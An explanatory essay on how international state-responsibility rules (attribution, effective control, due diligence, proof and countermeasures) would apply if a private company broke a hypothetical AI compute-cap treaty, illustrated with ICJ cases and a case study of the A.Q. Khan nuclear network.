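# When private firms, smugglers or researchers abroad break an AI treaty: is the state responsible?

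## When a private act counts as a state's act

State responsibility is the part of international law under which a state answers for breaking its obligations to other states. It fits artificial intelligence awkwardly because governments make treaties, but companies, traders and individual researchers build AI systems and move the chips that run them. An AI restraint agreement, in which states agree to limit the development, deployment or computing power of advanced AI, would therefore depend on the behaviour of many people who never signed it.

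Suppose two states agree to cap every AI cluster on their territory at 20,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). Inspectors then find a company in one of the states running 60,000 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. The company's government says it did not know. The other government must decide whether this is an offence by the company or a breach of the treaty by the state, and the answer affects what it may lawfully do next.

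The cap is hypothetical, because as of December 2026 no agreement known to be in force between states sets a binding limit on the computing power or capabilities of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The general rules on state responsibility would apply to an AI agreement unless its parties chose otherwise. The standard statement of these rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives the date of adoption as 3 August 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but they carry weight because the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, treats the central ones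 as customary law, which binds states without a signature.

Under Article 13, an act breaches an obligation only if the state already had that obligation when the act occurred. A company that builds a 60,000-chip cluster today therefore doesn't put any government in breach of a compute cap, whatever the government knew. A state could take on such an obligation through a treaty or a unilateral act. The International Law Commission cites France, which bound itself by unilateral act to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

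### Three separate questions

Governments in such a dispute can easily confuse three questions: who committed the act, whether it counts as an act of the state, and whether the state breached a duty of its own.

Technical attribution means establishing the fact of who carried out the act. Investigators would trace the chips, the electricity bills, the network logs and the chain of command inside the company. Legal attribution means treating a person's or company's conduct as the act of a state. International law sets the criteria for this, and a causal link between the government and the event is not enough by itself to meet them. Even if investigators are certain that the chief executive ordered the expansion to 60,000, it may not count as an act of the state.

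Whether the state breached a duty of its own is a separate question, because a government can fail to supervise a company that it never directed. Conduct can also be attributable to the state without breaching the treaty. If an army laboratory ran the cluster, the conduct is the state's, but there is no breach if the treaty contains an exception for it. Article 2 of the Commission's text requires both conduct attributable to the state and a breach of one of the state's obligations.

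The government in the example could not defend itself by arguing that the company broke no domestic law. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state's conduct is wrongful, so conduct that domestic law permits can still be a breach.

### Which acts belong to the state

International law does not make a state answer for everything its nationals and companies do. The International Law Commission gave two reasons: responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organisation, and people who act on their own account should count as autonomous. A company's act therefore does not count as a state's act merely because the state is the company's home state (where the company or its parent is incorporated) or the host state (where the cluster is located). The act must be connected to the machinery of government in one of the ways listed in the Articles.

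**Article 4** covers state organs, the bodies and officials that are part of the state, at any level. Their official acts always count as the state's, whatever their rank and however the state divides power internally. When Germany went to the International Court of Justice in 1999 to stop an execution in Arizona, the Court held that Arizona's governor had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States. It also doesn't matter whether the act was commercial, or whether domestic law denies the title "organ" to a body that in fact acts as one.

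If the cluster belongs to a military research institute or a provincial development office, its operation is therefore attributable to the state, even if ministers can prove they didn't know about it. An ordinary private company is not an organ, but state organs may still have been involved. A provincial office may have approved the grid connection, or a ministry may have issued guidance that encouraged companies to build beyond the cap. The Commission treats official guidance to the private sector as clearly attributable to the state, but whether giving it was a breach depends on the treaty.

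**Article 5** covers bodies that are not part of the state but have some governmental authority under its law, such as private guards who run a prison or an airline that carries out immigration checks. Only the governmental part of their work counts as an act of the state. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts but whose ticket sales do not. Training an AI model for profit looks much more like selling tickets than policing.

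But if the state has given the same company legal power to certify computing capacity on the regulator's behalf, a false certificate that the company issues for its own site would be the state's act. The accuser would not have to show that any ministry controlled the company, since Article 5 applies even to bodies with independent discretion. The category is narrow, however, and a law that merely permits an activity as part of the general regulation of the economy does not make those who engage in it public authorities.

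Under **Article 7**, acts that officials or the empowered bodies of Article 5 carry out in an official capacity remain the state's acts, even if those officials or bodies exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a French national, then took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means their status gave them.

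This rule exists partly because proof is difficult. In 1898 Italy, then in a dispute with Peru, asked Britain and Spain for their opinions on it. Spain replied in a note of 4 July that any other rule would end up authorising abuse, because in most cases nobody could prove in practice whether an agent had acted on orders. The same argument applies directly to a compute inspector who takes a bribe to keep the 60,000-chip site off the register, so his government cannot disown his act by showing that he ignored its instructions.

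Spain was speaking of officials, however, and the Commission limited Article 7 to officials and bodies with governmental authority. A ministry's orders to a friendly company are at least as hard to prove as orders to a policeman, but in the company's case the law still requires the accuser to prove them.

**Article 8** would be the focus of most of the argument over the example. It treats private conduct as the state's if the person or group is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. For instance, a government that recruits "volunteers" for a mission abroad is responsible for that mission.

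Suppose instead that the ministry hired the company to build a lawful cluster of 15,000 H100-equivalents, and the company built one four times that size. A state does not generally assume the risk that outsiders will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. Under the International Law Commission's approach, responsibility would depend on whether the excess was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the government had effective control of the operation, it would be responsible for the excess even though the company had ignored a particular instruction.

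State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, even if the state founded the company by a special law, unless the corporate form is used for fraud or evasion. The Commission relies on decisions of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the Iranian revolution. When a state-owned oil company seized property, the seizure was not attributed to Iran because nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, conduct was attributed to the state because the evidence showed that it had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result. For an AI company with the treasury as majority shareholder, board minutes showing whether the government's directors pushed through the expansion would therefore matter more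 than the share register.

Under **Article 11**, conduct that was not the state's at the time becomes so if, and to the extent that, the state later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. Approval alone is not enough, so a minister who calls the illegal cluster a triumph of national engineering has probably not adopted the conduct. A government very probably has if it takes over the site and orders the training run to continue. The Commission cites the capture of Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in May 1960 as a possible example. Israel's foreign minister called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied complicity, but Israel then put Eichmann on trial. When it is unclear whether a state directed a private group, the state's later adoption of the group's conduct can resolve the doubt.

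The remaining three articles cover organs lent to another state, people who step in when public authority collapses, and rebel movements that succeed. None is likely to matter for a data centre. The Commission describes its rules as cumulative, so several may apply to the same facts, and as limiting, so a state is not responsible for conduct of persons or entities that falls outside them unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Such an undertaking would be a special rule (*lex specialis*), a treaty provision that replaces the general rules between its parties. States have used such provisions to widen their responsibility for private activity in outer space and on the deep seabed. If an AI agreement has no such provision, the Commission's general rules apply between its parties.

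### How much control is enough

Article 8 leaves the word "control" undefined. Two courts have filled it with different content, in cases about armed groups with a foreign patron.

The earlier case arose from the war that the contras, Nicaraguan rebels, fought against the Sandinista government in the 1980s. Nicaragua sued the United States, arguing that the contras were simply American mercenaries and that their killings and kidnappings were therefore acts of the United States. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a contra force. The United States paid for military activities from 1981 until 30 September 1984, with spending capped at $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year. American agencies supplied intelligence and aircraft. American advisers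 at least worked closely with contra commanders to plan a number of operations, and may have planned them outright. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved the movement's leaders.

The judges held that American support for the contras did not make the contras' abuses American acts. They accepted that American participation might have been "preponderant or decisive" in financing and supplying the force, selecting its targets and planning the whole of its operation. But they still required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred, since the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. They also noted that in 1983 a congressional intelligence committee had assessed the contras as an independent force that Washington could control only by stopping its aid. By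 Nicaragua's own account, the fighting continued after the military aid stopped. The contras remained responsible for their own acts, and the United States had to answer for its conduct towards Nicaragua, including its support for the contras.

Thirteen years later, the Appeals Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia took a different view in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes during the war in Bosnia. Part of the law that applied to him depended on whether the war was international, so the Chamber had to decide how closely the authorities in Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. It saw no reason for international law to demand a high threshold of control in every situation and adopted a test of overall control, which requires a state to help plan and supervise a group's military operations, not just finance and equip it. By that standard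 the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Belgrade, and the conflict was international.

The majority openly disagreed with the *Nicaragua* test. The International Law Commission replied that the two courts had faced different questions. The tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals and used control to classify a war. It did not have to decide whether one state owed another reparation.

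The International Court of Justice returned to the question in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which concerned some of the same forces. Bosnian Serb troops killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges held that the killings were genocide and found that the government in Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, including the salaries of some of their officers.

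The Court first asked whether the Bosnian Serb army was in reality an organ of the Serbian state. It found that it was not, because the test requires "complete dependence" and the army had some real autonomy. The Court then asked whether Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation in which violations occurred. General influence over the army's actions was not enough. All indications were that members of the army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. Serbia was therefore not responsible for the genocide itself, but it was responsible for failing to prevent it.

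The strict test, effective control, would probably apply in the AI example, because the Court that decides cases between states has applied it twice, the second time after *Tadić*. Under overall control, an accuser could build a case from a joint planning committee, a state-approved research programme and regular supervision by a ministry. Under effective control, it would need evidence that officials directed the expansion past 20,000 or the unlawful running of the site. The three cases concerned armed groups and give no guidance on what the relevant "operation" would be for a data centre. If it is the data centre's whole life, a ministry that supervised construction would have trouble denying control. If it is a single training run lasting some weeks, the same ministry may have had nothing to do with it.

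One objection to the strict test is that it lets governments avoid responsibility by keeping their distance, which suits those that want plausible deniability (being able to credibly deny having ordered or known of an act). This is a serious objection, and the *Tadić* judges clearly disliked the high threshold. But the loose test would make a government that subsidises and helps to steer an industry responsible for breaches it neither ordered nor wanted, and most governments with an AI strategy give some support of this kind. The Bosnian judgment also weakens the objection, because Serbia won on attribution and still lost part of the case.

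### When the state answers for its own failure

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop certain harmful acts by others. A state that fails to take them commits its own breach, but the private act still does not count as the state's. The idea is older than the Articles. In 1923, gunmen on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border with Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and try the culprits.

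The International Court of Justice gave the duty its best-known form in its first contentious case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, with serious loss of life. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case, Judgment of April 9th, 1949* (1949) refers to minelaying by "persons unknown", so Britain could not say who had laid the mines, let alone attribute the act to a state. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) records that the Court still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5.

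Albania was held responsible because it knew about the minefield. According to the IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping and warned the approaching warships, and it did neither. The judges based that duty partly on every state's obligation not to "knowingly" let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

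In the example, the government's statement that it did not know about the cluster is, if true, a valid answer to a claim like the one in *Corfu Channel*. It can no longer give that answer once the inspectors hand over their report. If it then lets the cluster keep running, the other state can complain about the government's own conduct.

The use of the territory must also be contrary to another state's rights, and a large data centre, unlike a minefield in a shipping lane, does not obviously injure anyone. The right would therefore have to come from the AI agreement. If the agreement said only that "no party shall operate" a cluster above the cap, the company's government could argue that it had operated nothing and had promised nothing about companies. A promise to keep all clusters in its territory below the cap would rule out that argument. The International Law Commission stresses that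 whether there is a breach depends on the precise terms of the obligation, read in the light of its purpose and the facts.

The Bosnian case gives the fullest account of how much a government must do. The International Court of Justice described the obligation as one of conduct and not of result, so a state must use all means reasonably available to it but need not succeed. It is responsible if it manifestly fails to use those means, and the accuser does not have to show that using them would have worked. The duty in that case came from the Genocide Convention, and the standard may not transfer unchanged to other treaties.

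Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serb leadership than any other party to the Genocide Convention. Two court orders in 1993 had already required it to act, and it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide once Bosnian Serb troops had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. It did nothing and claimed to be powerless. A regulator that licenses data centres, controls the electricity supply and can seize chips would find it equally hard to argue that it had no means to act. A poor state with a foreign company's computing cluster in its desert could make that argument more credibly.

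The judges declared that Serbia had broken its obligation to prevent genocide, but they awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for that breach because they could not conclude with sufficient certainty that an attempt by Serbia to prevent the massacre would have succeeded. A state that proves only a failure of due diligence should expect the same difficulty in getting compensation.

The *Tehran Hostages* case of 1980 shows how a state can first fail to stop a private act and then adopt it as its own. Militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and held its staff. According to the International Law Commission's account of the judgment, the seizure was at first a private act, and Iran was responsible only for doing too little to prevent it or end it immediately. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced a policy of keeping the embassy occupied and the hostages confined to put pressure on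 the United States. Other Iranian authorities complied with the policy and repeatedly endorsed it. From that point the continuing occupation was an act of Iran, and the militants were in effect its agents.

The company's government could follow the same path in a few days. If it was lax before the discovery, it may have breached a duty to supervise. If it then refuses to close the site and announces that the cluster will keep running until the other side makes concessions, it has done much more than approve of the cluster's operation and has adopted it as its own.

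### Proof

The Commission left questions of evidence outside the Articles, so the rules of proof come from the courts. The basic rule is that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, and the other side's secrecy does not shift that burden. In the Bosnian case, Serbia refused to produce the full text of certain documents, and the International Court of Justice declined Bosnia's requests to obtain unedited copies. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court was free to draw its own conclusions from Serbia's refusal, but went no further.

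The standard of proof rises with the gravity of the charge. To find that Serbia had committed genocide, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence, and it applied the same standard to attribution. To find that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. These two standards are a large part of why the case came out as it did. Bosnia could not show that Belgrade had ordered the killings or knew of the decision when it was taken, but it could show that Belgrade must have seen the risk.

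No court has said what standard of proof would apply to a secret AI cluster. The charge is far less grave than genocide, which points to a lower standard, but a finding that a government had deliberately cheated on a security treaty would still be serious, and judges might want near certainty. In a case about expulsion from Iran, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal spoke of identifying with "reasonable certainty" the actors and their association with the state.

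Indirect evidence is admissible, and *Corfu Channel* is the leading authority. The British could not search Albania's shore installations or question its officers. The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what was happening there, or shift the burden of proof. But because of that control, the victim may rely more freely on inferences from circumstances, if they point the same way and leave no reasonable doubt. The Albanian authorities had kept a close watch on the strait, and the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines there without Albania's knowledge.

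Something similar might be possible for a data centre. A site with 60,000 advanced chips uses a lot of electricity and needs transformers, cooling equipment and imported hardware. If a state utility built the substation and customs officers cleared the shipments, a tribunal could infer that somebody in government knew about the site. It would be much harder to infer that somebody in government ordered it. In the Bosnian case, the Court would treat a pattern of atrocities as evidence of genocidal intent only if the pattern could point to nothing else. A government's silence about a cluster could reflect an order, but it could also reflect corruption, indifference or incompetence.

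The origin of the evidence matters as much as its content. Nicaragua submitted two manuals that it said the CIA had written for the contras. Only newspaper reports tied the *Freedom Fighter's Manual* to the agency, and the International Court of Justice refused to treat its publication as an American act. A congressional committee's report confirmed that the CIA had written the other manual, on psychological operations, and the Court accepted this. In the Bosnian case, the judges gave great weight to facts that the Yugoslavia tribunal had found at trial after cross-examination. They also gave great weight to a report by the UN Secretary-General because it was carefully prepared, drew on a wide range of sources and was written independently. A report by a neutral inspectorate would therefore carry more weight than a leak to the press or a summary from an intelligence service that will not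 reveal its sources.

A government's public remorse may not do much to establish state responsibility either. In June 2005, after Belgrade television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six prisoners near Srebrenica, the government issued a declaration. Bosnia presented it as an admission, but the Court took it to be a political statement.

### What the other state may do, and at what risk

The accusing government can recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or stop selling chips to the other country without proving anything, as long as no treaty obliges it to continue. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion, which requires no prior breach. Retorsion will probably be the safest course for a government with strong suspicions but weak evidence.

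A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the responsible state comply. It might stop honouring a technology-sharing agreement, for example, or freeze the other government's assets. The conditions in the Articles are strict:

- The target must be the state responsible for the breach, and the aim must be to end the breach or obtain reparation. Punishment is not a permissible aim.
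- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It must end once the other state has complied, and the injured state must suspend it if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court with power to bind both sides.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must leave diplomats and agreed procedures for settling disputes untouched.
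- It must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.

Judges allow some latitude in deciding whether a countermeasure is proportionate. When France stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, the United States suspended all of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this as not clearly disproportionate, because the dispute involved a principle of air transport policy as well as the airlines' losses. In another case, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary was in breach, but held that taking unilateral control of a shared river was disproportionate.

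A state would have to think carefully before answering an undeclared AI cluster with a larger one of its own. The Commission does not rule out a response in kind, and says that measures concerning the same obligation are more likely to be proportionate. But the injured state must prefer a reversible measure where it has a choice, and a training run is hard to undo once it has produced a model.

If an agreement has many parties and its cap protects a collective interest, any party may demand that a breach stop. The International Law Commission left open whether a party without a specific injury may also take countermeasures, because state practice was limited. It did record instances, including the trade sanctions that the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand adopted against Argentina in 1982, at Britain's request, after Argentina occupied part of the Falkland Islands.

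The injured state may instead rely on Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a party to suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may invoke the breach alone. If there are more parties, the others must generally agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, but a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last rule could well suit an agreement on AI restraint. Unlike suspension, which alters the obligations themselves, a countermeasure leaves them in place and temporarily excuses non-performance.

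Suspension and countermeasures both require a breach by the *state*, so proof that the company ran 60,000 H100-equivalents is not sufficient for either. The accuser must also show that the company's conduct is attributable to the state, or that the government failed to perform a duty of its own. If it can show neither, its own suspension or countermeasure is the only breach on the record. The International Law Commission says that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment "acts at its peril" and may incur responsibility for its own conduct if the assessment proves wrong. The state cannot defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest.

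A state that is right about another state's violation can still break the law in responding to it. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy went back to sweep the strait for mines without Albania's consent. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) notes in its summary of the case that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although Albania was responsible for the explosions. A government that sent agents into the company's data centre to count the racks would also risk violating the host state's sovereignty.

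## Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, directed a Pakistani state laboratory that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he also sold enrichment technology to foreign governments. Pakistan has maintained that he acted on his own, but even if he did, the sales may count as Pakistan's acts under the rule on unauthorised official acts. They may still not have broken any of Pakistan's obligations, since Pakistan never joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

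### From buying to selling

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He moved to Pakistan in late 1975 with stolen plans (Jaishankar, 2021, *The collective complicity for AQ Khan*) and soon founded the laboratory near Islamabad that became Khan Research Laboratories. He also took a list of about 100 suppliers of centrifuge parts and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again*.

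Pakistan could not buy an enrichment plant openly, so it bought the components. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) discusses a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, on this effort. The purchasing system relied on embassies, front companies, false end users and Pakistanis living abroad. One Dutch supplier, a lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have dealt with perhaps 1,000 European companies.

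By the late 1980s Khan had suppliers, shipping routes and surplus stock. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the P-2, whose steel rotor spins faster and enriches more uranium, and Khan could sell the retired machines. His scientists published papers on centrifuge design, and his laboratory handed out brochures at arms fairs. Many European and South African suppliers stayed with him because exports paid far better than Pakistan's secret programme had, according to the London dossier, as quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005) also traces the export business to one part of the state's procurement network.

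### Customers and suppliers

Iran was the first major customer. According to Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, three Iranian officials met Khan's associates in Dubai in 1987 to settle a plan for drawings, sample machines and components. Between 1994 and 1996 Iran received a second set of P-1 drawings and parts for 500 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, write that these machines came from Pakistan's own programme or from workshops under contract. Together the machines could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium each year for about a quarter of a bomb.

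The North Korean deal is the most obscure. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment. According to Mishra, Khan and his associates also gave technical help between 1998 and 2000.

Libya received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, then two sample P-2s in September 2000, and it ordered 10,000 P-2s. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. A plant with that many P-2s could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. Around the end of 2001, Libya also obtained a nuclear warhead design, apparently one that China had given Pakistan in the early 1980s.

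Pakistan had no spare stock on that scale, so the network had the parts made elsewhere:

- **Malaysia:** A factory called SCOPE made aluminium parts, about 15 percent of all the components for Libya. Its parent company said it did not know where they were going, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) reports. The parent's largest shareholder was the prime minister's son.
- **Dubai:** B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, organised the production and handled the money. Workshops sent their parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them for Libya.
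- **Switzerland:** Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, allegedly oversaw the work at the Malaysian factory. His father Friedrich had earlier come under suspicion of supplying Pakistan and Iraq.
- **Germany:** Gotthard Lerch had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a German vacuum-technology company that once supplied several secret nuclear programmes. He allegedly tried to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya from South Africa.
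- **South Africa:** A company called Tradefin built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into centrifuges and draws it out again. It also tried to make P-2 rotors and failed.

Some of these people knew what they were making. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, told the journalist Steve Coll that he had been three years from retirement and feared for his job and pension if he went to the authorities. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich 2006), which quotes the interview, concludes that such suppliers were motivated mainly by greed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they acted for the government of the country they worked in. The Malaysian prime minister's family tie to SCOPE is not a ground for attributing the company's conduct to Malaysia.

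### The exposure

On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. American and Italian officials removed five containers of Malaysian centrifuge parts. American and British intelligence already had informants inside the network, but the cargo gave them physical proof they could show others without exposing their sources. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its weapons programme. It then gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear programmes, an account of its foreign purchases.

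Pakistan's government at first resisted arresting Khan, whom most Pakistanis considered a national hero. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, later recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would go public within weeks. On 1 February Khalid Kidwai, the general who managed Pakistan's arsenal, told Pakistani journalists that Khan had signed a 12-page confession to helping Iran, Libya and North Korea. On 4 February Khan said on television that the activities had been "invariably initiated at my behest" (quoted in Clary, 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*) and described them as errors of judgement made in good faith. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

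Khan remained under house arrest, and Pakistan let no foreign investigator question him, though it passed on information and accepted written questions from the IAEA. Albright and Hinderstein considered this no substitute for direct access. When they wrote, Pakistan had detained many people over the affair but prosecuted none. On 2 May 2006 the Foreign Office declared the matter closed. The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) notes that Khan later retracted his confession. He also tried to clear his name in the Pakistani courts. He died in 2021.

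A tribunal would probably give little weight to either the confession or the retraction. Khan confessed in custody and received a pardon within a day, and no outsider ever cross-examined him. He also had a motive to retract, since he had a reputation to restore.

### Who approved the sales

Writers on the affair offer three explanations: Khan acted alone, parts of the army tolerated or encouraged him, or the sales were state policy.

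Musharraf gave the first, saying that the scientists had worked in secret with full autonomy because the programme could not have succeeded otherwise. Some evidence supports this. The laboratory's security officers reported to Khan, and their job was to keep outsiders away. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, an aide to Musharraf said that Khan had "a complete blank check". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported Clary's argument that the dangers for Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small, while the bank accounts of Khan and his associates showed that they had profited.

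But Musharraf also said that the three people privy to the nuclear programme's affairs between 1988 and 1999 were the president, the army chief and Khan. If so, two of the state's most powerful men had access to what was going on at the laboratory. Newspaper advertisements add to the doubt. In 1999 a government advertisement listed gas centrifuges among equipment for export, and in July 2000 the Commerce Ministry published an application form for exporting enriched uranium and plutonium. But an application form implies a licensing system and proves nothing about secret sales outside it.

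The evidence differs from one customer to the next. For the late-1980s sales to **Iran**, much of it concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991. Khan told investigators that Beg had approved the assistance. Beg denied this but confirmed that the two countries had discussed nuclear cooperation. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister at the time, said the Iranian leader Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told her in 1989 that Pakistan's military had offered nuclear technology. She said she refused to approve it. According to Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador, her successor and Pakistan's president later told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry out a nuclear agreement reached in 1991. Beg appears to have pursued a policy that civilian leaders would not endorse.

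The deliveries to Iran in the mid-1990s are harder to explain. Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who took part in an investigation of Khan, attributes them to Khan alone. According to *The Paradoxical State*, Open Magazine's review of his book, he reasons that the army had no motive to help because Pakistan and Iran by then had opposing interests in Afghanistan. The lack of a motive is weak evidence, however, and some Pakistani analysts thought centrifuges could not have left the country without the army's involvement.

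The Pakistani state had a clear interest in Khan's dealings with **North Korea**, because it was buying North Korean missiles through his laboratory. Bhutto admitted bringing missile blueprints back from Pyongyang in 1993. Accounts differ on how Pakistan paid. The Arms Control Association describes a barter of centrifuges for missiles after Pakistan ran short of foreign currency around 1996. Bhutto said that her government had paid in money, and Musharraf denied any exchange. Khan reportedly told investigators that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs knew of and approved his North Korean dealings, while Kidwai said that senior commanders knew nothing until 2000.

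Shipments to North Korea went out on chartered and Pakistani air force planes. This is weaker evidence of state involvement than it seems, because the missile trade gave those flights a legitimate purpose. Abbas again distinguishes two periods, with a state-backed barter in 1994 and Khan acting on his own from the late 1990s. The case for state policy is stronger here than for the other two buyers, because Pakistan got missiles it wanted from North Korea. But no published document shows that it gave centrifuges in exchange.

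**Libya** fits the rogue account best. Abbas attributes the deal to Khan and his private network, and there is little evidence that Pakistani authorities took part directly. Mishra, an Indian analyst who argues for state complicity, asks how Libya could have obtained a warhead design from a man who, according to Musharraf, knew only about enrichment. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that Khan may have had his own copy. The design papers included handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts that mocked a rival Pakistani programme, so the note-takers had probably worked for Khan.

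Khan's superiors still had reason to be suspicious. Musharraf removed him from the laboratory in March 2001, after Pakistani intelligence had followed him to Dubai, but Khan remained a government adviser and kept travelling while the Libyan deliveries continued. The London dossier concluded that Khan was both an official and a businessman, to degrees that varied with the circumstances, and that the government should have known what he was doing. Mian suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them. Jaishankar goes further and calls the account of Khan as a rogue a "useful fiction".

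### Whose acts and whose obligations

Who approved the sales matters less to attribution than the governments involved implied. Khan Research Laboratories was part of the state. When Khan, its director, sold machines from its stock, he used means that his office had given him. A wish for private profit would not change that, just as it did not in the *Caire* case. Rafsanjani also seems to have taken the offer to be Pakistan's, since he asked the prime minister for her approval. Deliveries from the laboratory's stock to Iran, North Korea and Libya were therefore probably acts of Pakistan, even if Khan told nobody.

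However, Khan no longer ran the laboratory when SCOPE shipped the Malaysian parts, between December 2002 and August 2003. The factory, the middleman and the money were private. The cargo of the *BBC China* therefore seems hard to attribute to Pakistan unless Pakistani officials had effective control of the production or the shipping.

The case against Pakistan is much weaker on breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its parties to supply enrichment equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. Pakistan never made that promise. *The Case Against False Symmetry* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) draws this distinction between Pakistan and Iran. An accuser also could not easily rely on the rule against helping another state to break the law. Under the International Law Commission's Article 16, the act must also have been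 wrongful if the helper had committed it. Iran committed a breach by hiding centrifuges from inspectors, but the NPT did not require Pakistan to declare its own.

Pakistan's responsibility could also be argued on other grounds. In autumn 1990, when Pakistan was bound by a UN embargo against Iraq, Khan offered Iraq centrifuge technology and a bomb design. If the offer was attributable to Pakistan, it may be the clearest breach of the whole affair, because the embargo covered promoting sales as well as the sales themselves. But Iraq suspected a sting and told inspectors that it had received nothing. Pakistani presidents had also given the United States written assurances in 1984 and 1990. Like France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, these might have been binding if the presidents intended them to be, but Pakistan would have owed the obligation only to the United States.

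The third argument would rest on customary law. The Marshall Islands made a similar argument about nuclear disarmament in 2014, when it sued Pakistan at the International Court of Justice under the NPT "and/or" related customary rules. The Court dismissed the case in 2016 because no dispute had existed when it was filed, so it never decided whether customary law bound Pakistan.

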